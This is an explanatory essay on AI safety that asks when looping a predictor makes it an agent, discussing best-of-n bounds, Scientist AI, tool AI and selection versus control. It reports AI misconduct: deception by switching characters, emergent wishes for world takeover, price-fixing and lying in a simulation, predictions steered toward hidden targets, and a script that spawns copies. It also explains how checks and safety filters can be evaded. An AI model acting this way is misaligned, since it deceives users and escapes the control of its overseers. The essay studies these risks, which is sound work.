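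The same arithmetic shows how much of the safety described by Cohen and Hutter remains after selection. Keeping the best of *n* drafts can make a plan at most *n* times as likely as it was in one draft. If a plan for world domination has a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing in a human-like draft, choosing among a thousand drafts raises that chance to at most one in a billion. Selecting at several steps can have a larger effect because the factors multiply. A loop that picks the best of ten actions at each of six steps can make some sequences up to a million times as likely as they would be for the person imitated. Choosing among a few drafts from a good imitator is therefore nearly as safe as using the imitator alone, but running a long search is not.

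A natural response is to make the scoring imitate people too, by asking the model how a decent person would rate each plan. If this scorer gives the theft a low rating, writing more drafts no longer makes theft more likely, and the table ends with nearly everyone taking the bus. The method can still fail if the scorer rates a bad plan highly. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a predictor forecasts what cameras will show, and a planner always picks the action that puts the most happy people on camera. The planner may find an action that only makes people look happy. They think carefully prompted predictors are the safest known way to get somewhat superhuman work out of language models, but they warn against using one directly for this kind of planning.

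Selection can also happen inside a model, where it isn't visible in a scaffold. Marks and colleagues imagine developers training a chatbot to hold its users' attention. The model might learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters according to which one the user finds engaging. The chatbot as a whole would then pursue attention even if none of its characters cared about it. In another example, a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer as a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, both characters are honest, but the system still deceives the user. Questioning either character would not reveal the deception, because it lies in how the model switches between them.

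### Experiments on character and score

A clean test would run the same loop with each of the four combinations of a scrupulous or ruthless character in the prompt and a score that does or does not penalise crime. If the model's conduct depended only on the character, that would favour the view that its goals are borrowed from human text, whereas conduct that depended only on the score would favour the view that they come from the loop. The experiments that Marks and colleagues survey come close to testing the effect of the character, though they mostly vary it through training rather than in the prompt.

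In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The model then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. The same year, two other teams, led by Wichers and by Tan, changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code. Training on essentially the same code no longer made the model broadly malicious. Insecure code suggests a malicious author when nobody asked for it, but an obedient one when the user did. The model's later conduct followed this implied character and not just the output it learned to produce.

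Measurements inside the networks support this explanation. In a version of GPT-4o that had become malicious in this way, Wang and colleagues (also in 2025) found an internal pattern they called the "toxic persona", which was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. The bad behaviour increased when they strengthened the pattern and decreased when they weakened it. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' internal states that measures how assistant-like the current character is, and that was present before the later training. Emotional conversations could make a model less assistant-like by this measure, as the borrowed-goals view predicts. In 2026, Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text. Adding descriptions of malign AIs made the resulting assistant more malign, and descriptions of benign AIs had the opposite effect.

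There is less evidence from agents told to maximize something, and it is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize profit in a simulated business, agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Both raise profits, so the objective explains them. But ruthless traders are also common in books and newspapers, and an instruction to maximize profit might well lead the model to imitate one. Repeating the simulation with an owner known for honest dealing would help separate the two explanations.

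Other results count against the idea that a trained chatbot is still only a predictor playing a part. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the words of a user who was tossing a coin to decide between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads", which led to the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias persisted over 50 variants with different tasks and with the sides of the coin exchanged, while the base model usually chose each side about half the time. The Assistant's preferences may affect everything the model writes, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

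Either explanation matters for the generate-score-select loop, which relies on the model for unbiased forecasts. A model that assigns too much probability to coin flips landing the way the Assistant would like may also overestimate how well the Assistant's preferred plans will work. The loop would then partly follow the Assistant's preferences even when they aren't part of its scoring rule.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they warn that researchers using current methods may find familiar, human-like patterns more easily than new ones. Networks that learned chess and Go from scratch by reinforcement learning try to win, though they had no human character to borrow from, so heavy training on results can create goals that don't come from people. Developers greatly increased such training of language models in 2025. Marks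 and colleagues did not notice the Assistant becoming a worse guide to behaviour that year, but they think it could as the training grows.

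## The claim that a loop can be kept from becoming an agent

A program can search for the best action without carrying it out. In his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky argued that software usually keeps these steps separate. One example was Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. On television Watson spoke its best answer, but its operators could just as easily have had it display its top candidates with scores. If developers build powerful AI in the same way, they can keep the search and leave out the step that carries out the action.

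Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without approval. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix automatically. These examples show that separating advice from action isn't the norm, but Karnofsky was right that engineers can do it. They could add an approval step to a fuel system, and they leave it out because the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. Separation protects nobody, though, if people follow the advice anyway, so later proposals also restrict the system's training, task and memory.

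### Understanding without the habit of pursuit

In the 2021 conversations with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that an AI could understand the world much better than people do and still be poor at pursuing aims. Evolution gave people drives suited to surroundings where staying alive took constant effort. A system trained mainly to predict would by default lack many of these drives, because its training would put little pressure on it to develop them.

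Ngo imagined an AI trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It might be excellent at finding patterns in the results, but if left running for a month, it would forget what it was doing, much as GPT-3 became incoherent in long texts. Following a plan for a month is a separate skill that its training never required. Ngo hoped that such systems could help solve alignment before anyone built an AI capable of deciding to take over the world.

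Yudkowsky thought these abilities were harder to separate than they looked. A system that learns to drive red cars can very nearly drive blue ones without having seen any. Yudkowsky also recalled a language model that was trained on sequences of about 380 tokens and then handled sequences of about 4,000. Ngo found a tenfold increase unsurprising, but the same increase would turn an AI that stays on track for three days into one that stays on track for a month.

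Ngo's argument is about what training leaves out, and developers have since supplied much of that by training models on tasks as well as on prediction. Today's agents therefore show that the gap can be closed, but not how large it would be for a model trained only on prediction.

Yudkowsky conceded that a superhuman prover of formal theorems could plausibly exist without being an agent. He thought an AI that proved theorems from a mass of shallow patterns would need an outer program to direct its search, like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go player. But he thought that program might be powerful enough "without being reflective", that is, without reasoning about itself. He still considered search itself dangerous once it was strong enough.

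Formal proofs are a special case because a computer can check them and they need not refer to anything on Earth. Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed why science is harder to contain. People have to understand and judge the results, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. If it also designs experiments, it is searching for arrangements that will have particular effects. Yudkowsky placed an AI that only analysed data it did not help collect, such as particle collider records, somewhere between mathematics and active science.

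Yudkowsky objected that such systems wouldn't be useful enough. He joked that he could make a perfectly safe rock for anyone who knew how to save the world with one. He believed that whoever first built AGI would have to use it to stop others from building a lethal one, and he knew of no theorem whose proof would do that. This is a very high standard. AI agents proved several long-open theorems in 2026, and the proofs were valuable even though they didn't meet it. However, those agents were not the narrow prover he had described.

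### Drexler's services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a way to get broad ability from narrow systems, an approach he called comprehensive AI services. Instead of one general agent, he described a growing collection of services that each do one kind of task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or looking for flaws in someone else's design. Together they could eventually do any task, including developing new services.

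Each service has a bounded task and limits on its time and computing power, and it stops once it delivers a result. A translation service can be far better than any human translator without trying to affect what readers do with the translation. Several services could contribute to a larger plan, with some proposing options, others criticising them, and people choosing. For the seaside weekend, one service would list trains, another would compare hotels, and a third would check the total cost, and each would stop after returning its answer.

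But a system made of bounded services can itself be unbounded. A single call to a language model is already a bounded service, and an act-and-observe loop consists of many such calls. If a manager program keeps assigning tasks to services to maximize a company's profits, the whole system pursues profit, however limited each service is. Drexler's bounds therefore also have to apply to the program that assigns the tasks. In his account, people mostly assign them, so much of the safety depends on people continuing to do so.

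### Scientist AI

The most detailed current proposal is Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide it into a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and it gives each a probability. Longer theories start at a disadvantage, with each extra bit of description halving the starting probability. The inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. It takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and estimates

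P(*Y* | *X*, data) = sum over all theories *t* of P(*t* | data) × P(*Y* | *X*, *t*)

Suppose two theories explain the evidence about a drug equally well. According to one, the drug will harm 40% of patients, and according to the other, none. The inference machine should put a patient's risk at 20%. An ordinary network might settle on either theory and report 40% or 0% with unjustified confidence.

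Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because knowing how something works is often much simpler than working out what follows from it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. Once the world model contains good theories, it can generate any number of imaginary cases for training the inference machine.

Neither part is supposed to want anything. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as resting on three things: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. They aim for high intelligence while limiting the other two. Several features of the design serve this aim:

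- The training target depends only on a fixed set of data. Nothing rewards the system for what happens after it gives an answer.
- Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions. The system therefore has no equally good answers among which it could choose for their effects.
- The system keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer.
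- The training data distinguish "someone wrote *X*" from "*X* is true". If a person writes that they want power, the system has to explain why they wrote it, whereas a language model learns to continue in the same vein.

The last feature is meant to address the worry that predictors acquire goals from human text. It works only if the system learns what "*X* is true" means in subjects such as politics, where nearly all the data are things people have said.

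Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, added a mathematical argument about training. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set limit, even with a safety filter in place. Their theorem is

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors found at any one level of error before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate either number for a real system. The theorem follows easily once *C* has a limit, so the case for safety depends on the reasons to think both numbers are small.

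The reason to expect a small *R* is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and a certain harm occurs only if it misjudges 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would misjudge any given reply, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 mistakes. Bengio and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Real mistakes often share a cause. For example, a predictor that had never learned to recognise slow manipulation might misjudge all 10,000 replies.

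The evidence so far is theoretical. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025 to develop the design, lists publications on theory and on experiments with existing language models, but none with results from a trained Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article, describes the system as still under construction.

### What happens if someone puts Scientist AI in a loop

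Bengio and his co-authors agree that a loop could turn their predictor into an agent. In 2025, they described how a user could do this by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, having a scaffold carry out the answers, and feeding each new observation into the next question. They added that this could happen inadvertently. They proposed defending against it with a second copy of the system that blocks risky questions and answers, tight security around access, and laws. They thought technical measures alone would not be enough.

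In the 2026 version, the scaffold is part of the design. Any agency the system needs goes into ordinary code that people can inspect, while the predictor supplies forecasts and estimates the risk of each proposed action. The design assumes that a predictor and a loop can together pursue goals. Scientist AI's claimed advantage is that an auditor could read those goals in the code, and the weights would contain no hidden ones. But reading a line that tells the program to maximize profit doesn't show an auditor which plans will score highest. An honest predictor would still report that theft was the cheapest way to reach the beach, and a badly written scaffold would choose it.

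### Five conditions for a bounded loop

These proposals restrict loops in overlapping ways. No single proposal insists on all of the following conditions, but together they describe what a bounded loop would look like. In the case of the seaside weekend:

- Closed set of actions: the program can only combine journeys from a timetable.
- Score that is not about the outside world: it rates an itinerary by the printed times and prices, whatever anyone does afterwards.
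- No state carried between tasks: the next request starts from nothing.
- Fixed budget: the program compares 100 itineraries and stops.
- Person or checker at the last step: the traveller decides whether to buy the tickets.

Restricting a program to a fixed set of actions may not limit their effects, which depend on what the recipient can do with the output. A program that can only write English sentences has a short list of permitted characters, but its output can include a request for a reader to do anything. A formal proof is much safer when the only recipient is a proof checker, which returns "valid" or "invalid" and does nothing else. Explaining the same proof to a mathematician is less contained, because a person can act on the explanation in many ways.

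A fixed budget limits selection, since the number of drafts caps how much more likely a bad plan can become. But the budget applies only to the search, not to any process the output starts. In Veedrac's story, two short questions were enough for the model to produce a script that could keep starting new copies. A budget therefore protects people only if the output can't start another process without its own budget.

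Clearing the system's memory is less effective than it sounds, because users carry information forward. A researcher who wants useful advice on the next experiment has to include the results of the last one. Yudkowsky noted that limiting how far back a system can look fails if the material it sees depends on earlier events. Bengio and colleagues considered a hidden agent that works out its situation from clues in the question. They suggested leaving references to the AI out of the question, or telling the AI to assume it is disconnected from the world. Such references are easier to leave out of a question about chemistry than out of one about a company that uses the AI every day.

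A check at the last step only works if the checker can recognise a bad answer. Yudkowsky gave the example of an oracle that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer. No human can confirm that the protein will fold as claimed, though another AI might be able to. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch and a Scientist AI that forecasts the consequences before it is installed, along with independent verification and operational controls. Independent verification is important because a second copy of the same predictor may miss the same problems.

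Even accurate checks of single answers may miss a harm that builds up over many answers. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, and the checker approves any answer that raises that chance by no more than 1% of its current value. If the effects multiply, 1,000 answers at that limit raise the chance about 21,000-fold, to roughly 2%. Bengio and colleagues accept that many individually acceptable answers could add up like this. One remedy they mention is a total allowance of risk for the whole period of use, with each approved answer using up part of it.

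The score is the hardest of the five to isolate from the outside world. Developers can train a predictor purely for accuracy on old data, then release several versions to see which one customers prefer. If they keep the favourite, they have selected it for its effect on customers, even though no step of its training did. The favourite may be the most flattering version rather than the most accurate. Bengio and colleagues therefore rule out choosing between versions by how they perform after release. They do allow later observations in the data for a new version, but only as evidence to explain, not as a reward.

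### Predictions that alter what they predict

A score for accuracy can itself bring the outside world back in, because a published prediction may change the event it is about. Let *F*(*q*) be the chance that an event happens if a predictor announces a probability of *q*. An announcement is accurate when

*q* = *F*(*q*)

Suppose a bank's depositors stay calm if the announced chance of failure is below 30%, and the bank then fails 5% of the time. If the announced chance is 30% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails 90% of the time. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate once announced. Judging a predictor only on accuracy therefore doesn't favor the harmless 5% forecast, and a predictor with a hidden aim could choose either forecast without being wrong.

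Sometimes no forecast is accurate once people hear it. If people hear that a beach has at least a 50% chance of being crowded, most stay away and the true chance drops to 10%. If they hear a lower figure, they come, and the chance rises to 90%. The most accurate possible forecast is 50%, which is still off by 40 percentage points.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That question has a single correct answer, which announcing it cannot change. This may work well for the bank, since depositors who hear nothing presumably stay calm. For the beach, the correct answer to the hypothetical question is 90%, but publishing it will empty the beach. The method stops the predictor from steering events through its choice of answer, but the forecasts describe a world in which nobody uses them.

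In the 2026 design, the predictor estimates the effect of announcing each possible figure, and the scaffold then picks one by a written rule. When several forecasts would come true, the rule can favour the safest, so the scaffold now determines what happens to the bank instead of the predictor. The system also compares the risk of announcing a figure with the risk of giving no answer, and withholds the figure if announcing it would add too much risk. This assumes that withholding a figure is safe, but if the system normally publishes a forecast for every bank, one missing forecast could start the rush.

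Training is supposed to stop the predictor itself from steering. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a chance of moving up between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor with a hidden target could therefore move the number to +10 while making only accurate forecasts. To prevent this, they require the predictor to treat up and down symmetrically, so that if it favours moving up at −5, it must equally favour moving down at +5. It then can't steer towards +10 from both sides of zero, but it can still steer towards zero, because doing so is symmetric. The protection is therefore strongest where outcomes have equally likely counterparts, and it's not obvious that a bank's survival and failure are counterparts in this sense.

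### What the conditions cost

The conditions restrict a theorem prover very little, because its actions are steps in a proof, its score comes from a checker, and it can start afresh on each theorem. They are much more restrictive for many jobs that people want AI to do.

| Condition | What the user gives up |
| --- | --- |
| Closed set of actions | Errands and negotiations in which useful options turn up along the way |
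| Score not about the outside world | Improving a product by watching what customers do |
| No state between tasks | An assistant that learns a user's habits or runs a project for months |
| Fixed budget | Problems that turn out to need more work than anyone allowed for |
| Person or checker at the last step | Work that has to happen faster than anyone can check it |

Scientific research is an intermediate case. Bengio and colleagues propose that Scientist AI suggest experiments and that people carry them out. It would favour experiments likely to reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment yields one bit of information and settles the question when they predict opposite results, but yields no information when they predict the same result. A day of human review adds about 3% to the time for an experiment that takes a month, but it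 would take up nearly all of the time if a robot laboratory could run an experiment every minute.

A bounded loop may also lose customers to rivals that drop the conditions. Bengio and colleagues answer that a scaffold can still search databases, run code and call other tools, as long as the purpose is a more accurate answer to the current question. Such a scaffold would recover much of the lost usefulness in research, but it wouldn't book a hotel or run a company. They leave the design of a full agent to later work, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as the direction of the group's current research. The safety argument does not yet cover those extensions, which would compete most directly with today's agents.

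## Choosing among candidates versus steering events

A program that drafts a thousand proofs and keeps the best one puts a predictor in a loop, and so does an agent that runs a company. The program's 999 discarded drafts have no effect outside the computer, but if the agent hires a bad supplier, the company is harmed. People who disagree about looped predictors often have different cases like these in mind, so part of their disagreement is about what kind of optimizer a loop makes.

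### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, named the two kinds of optimization in *Selection vs Control* (2019). Yudkowsky had measured optimization power by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities, and Demski asked what that space consists of.

In selection, the process can build and test any of the possibilities. Demski's example is a search method called simulated annealing. To plan a delivery round, for example, the program makes a small change to the current route, scores the result and usually keeps the better version. Early in the run, it also accepts some worse versions so that it doesn't get stuck on a route that no small change can improve. A route's score doesn't depend on which routes the program tried before, and only the final route matters.

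A control process takes a single path through the world. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors, adjusts its course and reads them again, and each adjustment affects which paths remain open. It never flies the alternative paths, so its target is small only in comparison with all the places those flights might have ended. Control is therefore harder to measure than selection, because measuring it requires an assumption about what an unguided missile would have done.

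Control doesn't require search. A thermostat steers with one sensor and a simple rule. A plant reaches complicated goals in complicated surroundings, though no part of it stores a description of them. A missile may track where its target is going, but it probably calculates its course from a formula without comparing options. Demski thought systems on this scale start to look like agents before they reach the point of searching.

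Chess programs do both selection and control. Playing a real game is control because each move counts, but the program chooses each move by trying many imagined ones, which is selection. Demski remarked that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. Running a search efficiently is also a control problem, because the program has to decide which candidate to test next and can't get back the time each test takes.

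### Searching in a model and searching in the world

A related distinction is where the trials take place. A visitor who wants the quickest walk from the hotel to the beach can time each of three routes on foot, or add up the distances on a map. Either way, the visitor compares three numbers and keeps the smallest. Walking needs no map, so errors in a map can't affect the result. A map takes work to make and may show a footpath that has since closed, but it can be reused for other routes, such as the next visitor's walk to the station.

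This explains much of the appeal of putting a language model in a loop. The model covers an enormous range of subjects, though only roughly, and its developers have already paid to train it. A program can use the same model to compare bus routes or business plans.

Searching in a model isn't the same as selection, though the two often go together. Natural selection, for example, tests its candidates in the world, as living animals, rather than in a model. Demski pointed out that when a controller contains a search, the search succeeds if it finds an option that scores well in the model, but the controller succeeds only if that option works in reality.

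### Flint's definition

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, which Flint calls the basin of attraction, to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A system can meet this definition whether or not it searches.

One of the examples is a short program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces (*x*² − 2)². In symbols, with *s* for a small step size:

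next *x* = *x* − *s* × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Outside the basin, though, a negative guess leads to −1.414, the other square root, and a very large one makes the numbers grow towards infinity.

Builders on a construction site pass the same test, because they rebuild a wall if somebody knocks it down. Billiard balls fail it, since moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap also fails, because it keeps water in but doesn't bring back water that is already outside.

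Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system, because a barrier will stop it. A robot built to get the ball to the bottom would move it past the barrier. The robot also makes the system easy to redirect, since a tiny change in its memory could make it carry the ball to the highest point just as competently. Looped predictors are extremely easy to redirect, because the user only has to replace "beach" with "mountains" in the prompt.

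The definition can be used to find where a loop's target is. Suppose a program is choosing the best of 100 itineraries, and someone deletes the leading one halfway through. The program will probably finish with another that is nearly as good, so it is an optimizing system, but its target is a piece of text in the computer's memory. If the railway cancels a train on the chosen itinerary an hour later, the program does nothing. An agent that notices the cancellation and books a bus has a target in the world, which is to get the traveller to the beach.

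A single call to a predictor is probably not an optimizing system. Flint classes a network that identifies faces the same way, as an intelligent system that isn't moving toward any target. But the definition has a gap, because a model that writes a superb plan at the first attempt, like the one in Veedrac's story, has no process to disturb, yet the plan could still be dangerous.

### Where real loops fall

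| Loop | Kind of optimization | Effect of a bad trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n: draw *n* outputs and keep the one with the highest score | Selection | Wasted computing time |
| Evolutionary program search: a model rewrites the best programs so far, and a test scores each new version | Selection over many rounds | Wasted computing time, if the programs run in a sealed environment |
| Act and observe: the model writes an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the model reads the result | Control | A change in the world |
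| Simulate before acting: the model forecasts several actions, and the scaffold carries out the best | Selection in a model, inside control of the world | None while the action is imagined, a change in the world once it is real |

WebDreamer belongs in the last row. The classification depends on a program's environment as well as the program itself. A coding agent that works on a copy of some files can restore the copy after a mistake, so its actions are close to trials with no lasting effect. The same agent is engaged in control if it has access to a company's live database.

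### How far one round of selection can go

For best-of-n, it is possible to say how far selection can move a predictor from its usual behaviour. Let P(*y*) be the probability that a single draft is *y*, and Q(*y*) the probability that the loop's final choice is *y*. The usual measure of the shift, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

shift = sum over all outputs *y* of Q(*y*) × log(Q(*y*) / P(*y*))

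With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

shift ≤ log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

To derive the formula, let *v* be the share of possible outputs that a draft beats. For a single draft, *v* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Keeping the best of *n* drafts multiplies the probability of each value by *n* × *v*^(*n*−1). This factor reaches *n* only for a draft that beats every other possible output. Averaging its logarithm over the winning drafts gives log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

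The limit grows slowly with the number of drafts, from 1.4 nats for 10 to about 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) for 1,000 and 12.8 nats for a million. Beirami and colleagues showed that the true shift can be much smaller than the formula gives, though other researchers had often treated the formula as exact. If a model can answer only "train" or "bus", each with probability one half, selection can at most double the chance of either, so the shift never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7 nats. The formula is nearly exact when the model has so many possible outputs that it rarely repeats itself, as with long texts.

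A shift of a few nats can still matter a great deal. In the earlier example of a thousand plans for the seaside weekend, selection raised the chance of paying with a stranger's bank card from 0.1% to 63.2%, yet the total shift across all three options (train, bus and stranger's card) is only about 4.2 nats.

Some loops keep drafting until a result is good enough, like a coding agent that tries again until its tests pass. If a fraction *w* of drafts would pass, the loop needs 1/*w* drafts on average, and Beirami and colleagues give the shift as log(1/*w*). If one draft in a million would pass, the shift is 13.8 nats. The number of drafts is unlimited unless someone sets a limit.

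### Selecting at every step

The limit is far higher when a program selects during the writing of a plan instead of at the end. Suppose a plan has 50 steps. At each step, the program drafts 16 continuations, keeps the best and goes on from there. Beirami and colleagues showed that the limits for the separate steps add up:

shift ≤ 50 × (log 16 − 15/16) ≈ 50 × 1.84 ≈ 92 nats

This takes only 800 short drafts. To allow the same shift by choosing among finished plans, a program would have to compare about 10^40 of them, which would take more than 10^23 years at a billion plans a second.

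The 92 nats are an upper limit, and they don't measure whether the plan gets better. For the plan to improve, the scores have to be informative at every step. Selecting at every step is then like opening a lock that clicks whenever a dial reaches the right position. If the lock has 50 dials with 16 positions each, a thief can open it in at most 800 tries. If it gave no sign until every dial was right, the thief would face about 10^60 combinations.

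The early steps of a real plan rarely show clearly whether it will succeed. The cheapest first train may arrive after the last bus has left, and a chess player who takes the queen may lose the game. To score an unfinished plan well, the program needs a forecast of how the plan will turn out if it continues from there. Researchers call a function that makes such forecasts a value function. A predictor with broad knowledge can make them for many kinds of plan, though errors in the forecasts may mislead the search at every step.

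This kind of selection also requires that the program can undo the options it rejects. It can discard text and imagined actions, but an agent can't send 16 emails, see which gets the best reply and unsend the other 15.

### What steering depends on

An agent that acts in the world has to rely on what it observes. In 1999, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much an observation can help. They measured control by how far it reduces uncertainty about the state of a system. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the result for a single action as

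reduction with feedback ≤ largest reduction without feedback + information the controller has about the state

Suppose a room is equally likely to be at any of 16 temperatures, which is 4 bits of uncertainty. A cooler that always lowers the temperature by eight levels leaves 16 possibilities, so it removes no uncertainty. If the cooler instead has a sensor that reports only whether the room is in the warmer or the cooler half, and it runs only when the room is in the warmer half, eight possibilities remain. The one bit from the sensor has let the cooler remove one bit of uncertainty.

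This limit and the one for selection measure different things, so 92 nats of selection isn't directly comparable to a number of observed bits. Selection improves with more candidates, as long as the program can score them, while control improves with better information about what is happening. An agent that reads a full error message after each command has much more information to act on than one that learns only that the command failed. But low uncertainty doesn't guarantee success, since a faulty thermostat can keep a room reliably too hot.

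### When every trial counts

Mathematicians have used the multi-armed bandit problem to study what is lost in trying out options. In this problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Suppose instead that a town has ten cafés, and the quality of the meals at each one varies. A guidebook writer eats *n* meals and then recommends one café. The writer's simple regret, *r*, is how much worse the recommended café is than the best one, regardless of any bad meals along the way. A holidaymaker cares about every meal. The holidaymaker's cumulative regret, *R*, is the total amount by which all *n* meals fell short of the best café's average.

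These two people should behave differently. According to *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008), the writer should visit every café a number of times proportional to *n*, while the holidaymaker should visit each of the worse ones only about log *n* times. A strategy that guarantees a smaller *R* must accept a larger *r*. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) puts the trade-off in a formula, where *C* is a positive constant:

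*r* ≥ exp(−*C* × *R*)

If the holidaymaker does well and *R* grows only like log *n*, the right-hand side shrinks no faster than some power of 1/*n*, whereas the writer's error can shrink exponentially.

Demski counts the bandit problem as control because every choice has a real payoff, even though eating at a café doesn't change how good it will be next time. A chess program searching for a move, by contrast, is in the guidebook writer's position, because it can lose a million imagined games without harm if it then finds a good move. *Asymmetric Move Selection Strategies in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2016) treats the choice of a move this way and counts the rewards collected during the search as irrelevant.

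A program that explores boldly therefore suits a simulator but not a live account. Demski gives the example of training a neural network on a website that people are using. Training can make a network much worse for a while before improving it, which is fine in a laboratory but not for the site's visitors.

Real trials also change the conditions for later ones. A program that drafts 16 complaints to a railway company and sends the best one has affected the company once. An agent that sends all 16, learning from each refusal, may find by the fifth that the company has flagged the traveller's account, and a mistake in the third stays on file. This gives developers a reason to run as many trials as possible inside a model, as Gu and colleagues did with WebDreamer. The agent then makes fewer mistakes in the world, but anyone who watches only its actions sees fewer of the bad options it considered.

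### What the distinction settles

If a loop is mainly one round of selection over finished text, the people who think loops can stay bounded have the stronger argument. The number of drafts limits how far selection can shift the output from what the predictor would usually write, no draft has any effect until someone uses it, and a person can inspect the single output. Karnofsky had this situation in mind when he described his tool, and Bengio and colleagues try to preserve much of it. Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation is also strongest here, because the output stays fairly close to what a person might write.

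Yudkowsky's view that the search itself is dangerous has more support when selection happens at every step of a long plan. If the scores are informative, a few hundred short drafts can lead to plans that nobody would see by asking the same predictor once.

The plain act-and-observe loop counts against the claim that looping creates the optimizer. Its scaffold carries out whatever the model writes next, without choosing among candidates. If such an agent still reaches its goal after a setback such as a cancelled train, most of the skill must come from the model. The model may be imitating a person who handles setbacks well, or it may have learned to handle them in later training. With a base model, this fits the view that looped predictors get their goals from human text. The loop still provides observations and the chance to act on them, and Branwen's argument that some knowledge comes only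 from acting applies here.

None of this settles whether a particular system is safe, partly because selection can produce a controller. In Veedrac's story, the model answered with a script that would have started an unlimited series of actions if the user had run it. The number of drafts behind such a script is little help in predicting what it will do.

It is also often unclear which label applies. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Ngo describes people as selecting a distant goal, such as a career, and then using control to stay on course. He suggests that the choice of career may also serve a control process, one that keeps people's lives in line with their idea of who they are. Demski came to suspect that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system, and remained somewhat confused about how they relate.

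A commenter on Ngo's post proposed treating the distinction as a matter of degree, depending on how much the system has to predict using its model of the world. A dancer who learns six dances and performs them all for a coach only has to trust that a competition judge will share the coach's taste. A dancer who picks one dance in advance must also predict how well they will learn it. By this measure, a loop that scores programs by running them relies on little prediction, while one that scores speeches by forecasting how voters will react relies on a lot, however many drafts it compares.

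## When a loop makes a predictor more capable

Premise 4 of the argument says that a loop can achieve things the same predictor could not achieve when asked once. How far this is true depends mostly on how well the loop can check the predictor's work, which varies enormously between kinds of task. For example, drawing a thousand answers from a predictor is no more useful than drawing one unless the loop has a way to identify the good ones.

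### The generator-verifier gap

The generator-verifier gap is the extent to which a system can recognise a good answer better than it can produce one. The gap is large for factoring. Someone who looks for the prime factors of 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn will fail 22 times before reaching 83, but someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap is close to zero for an isolated fact, such as who won a village election in 1926, because a person who doesn't know the winner's name usually won't recognise it either.

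The verifier is whatever judges the candidates, such as a test, a proof checker, a person or another model. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are right, *t* the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

precision = *t* × *p* / (*t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

If the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, *t* equals *f* and the precision is *p*. The loop is then no more accurate than the predictor alone, and it takes more compute. The loop adds ability when accepted answers are right more often than drafts in general.

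Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved a formula for a loop that draws *N* independent drafts and hands in one of the accepted ones at random. With *s* for the share of all drafts that the verifier accepts,

chance of success = precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

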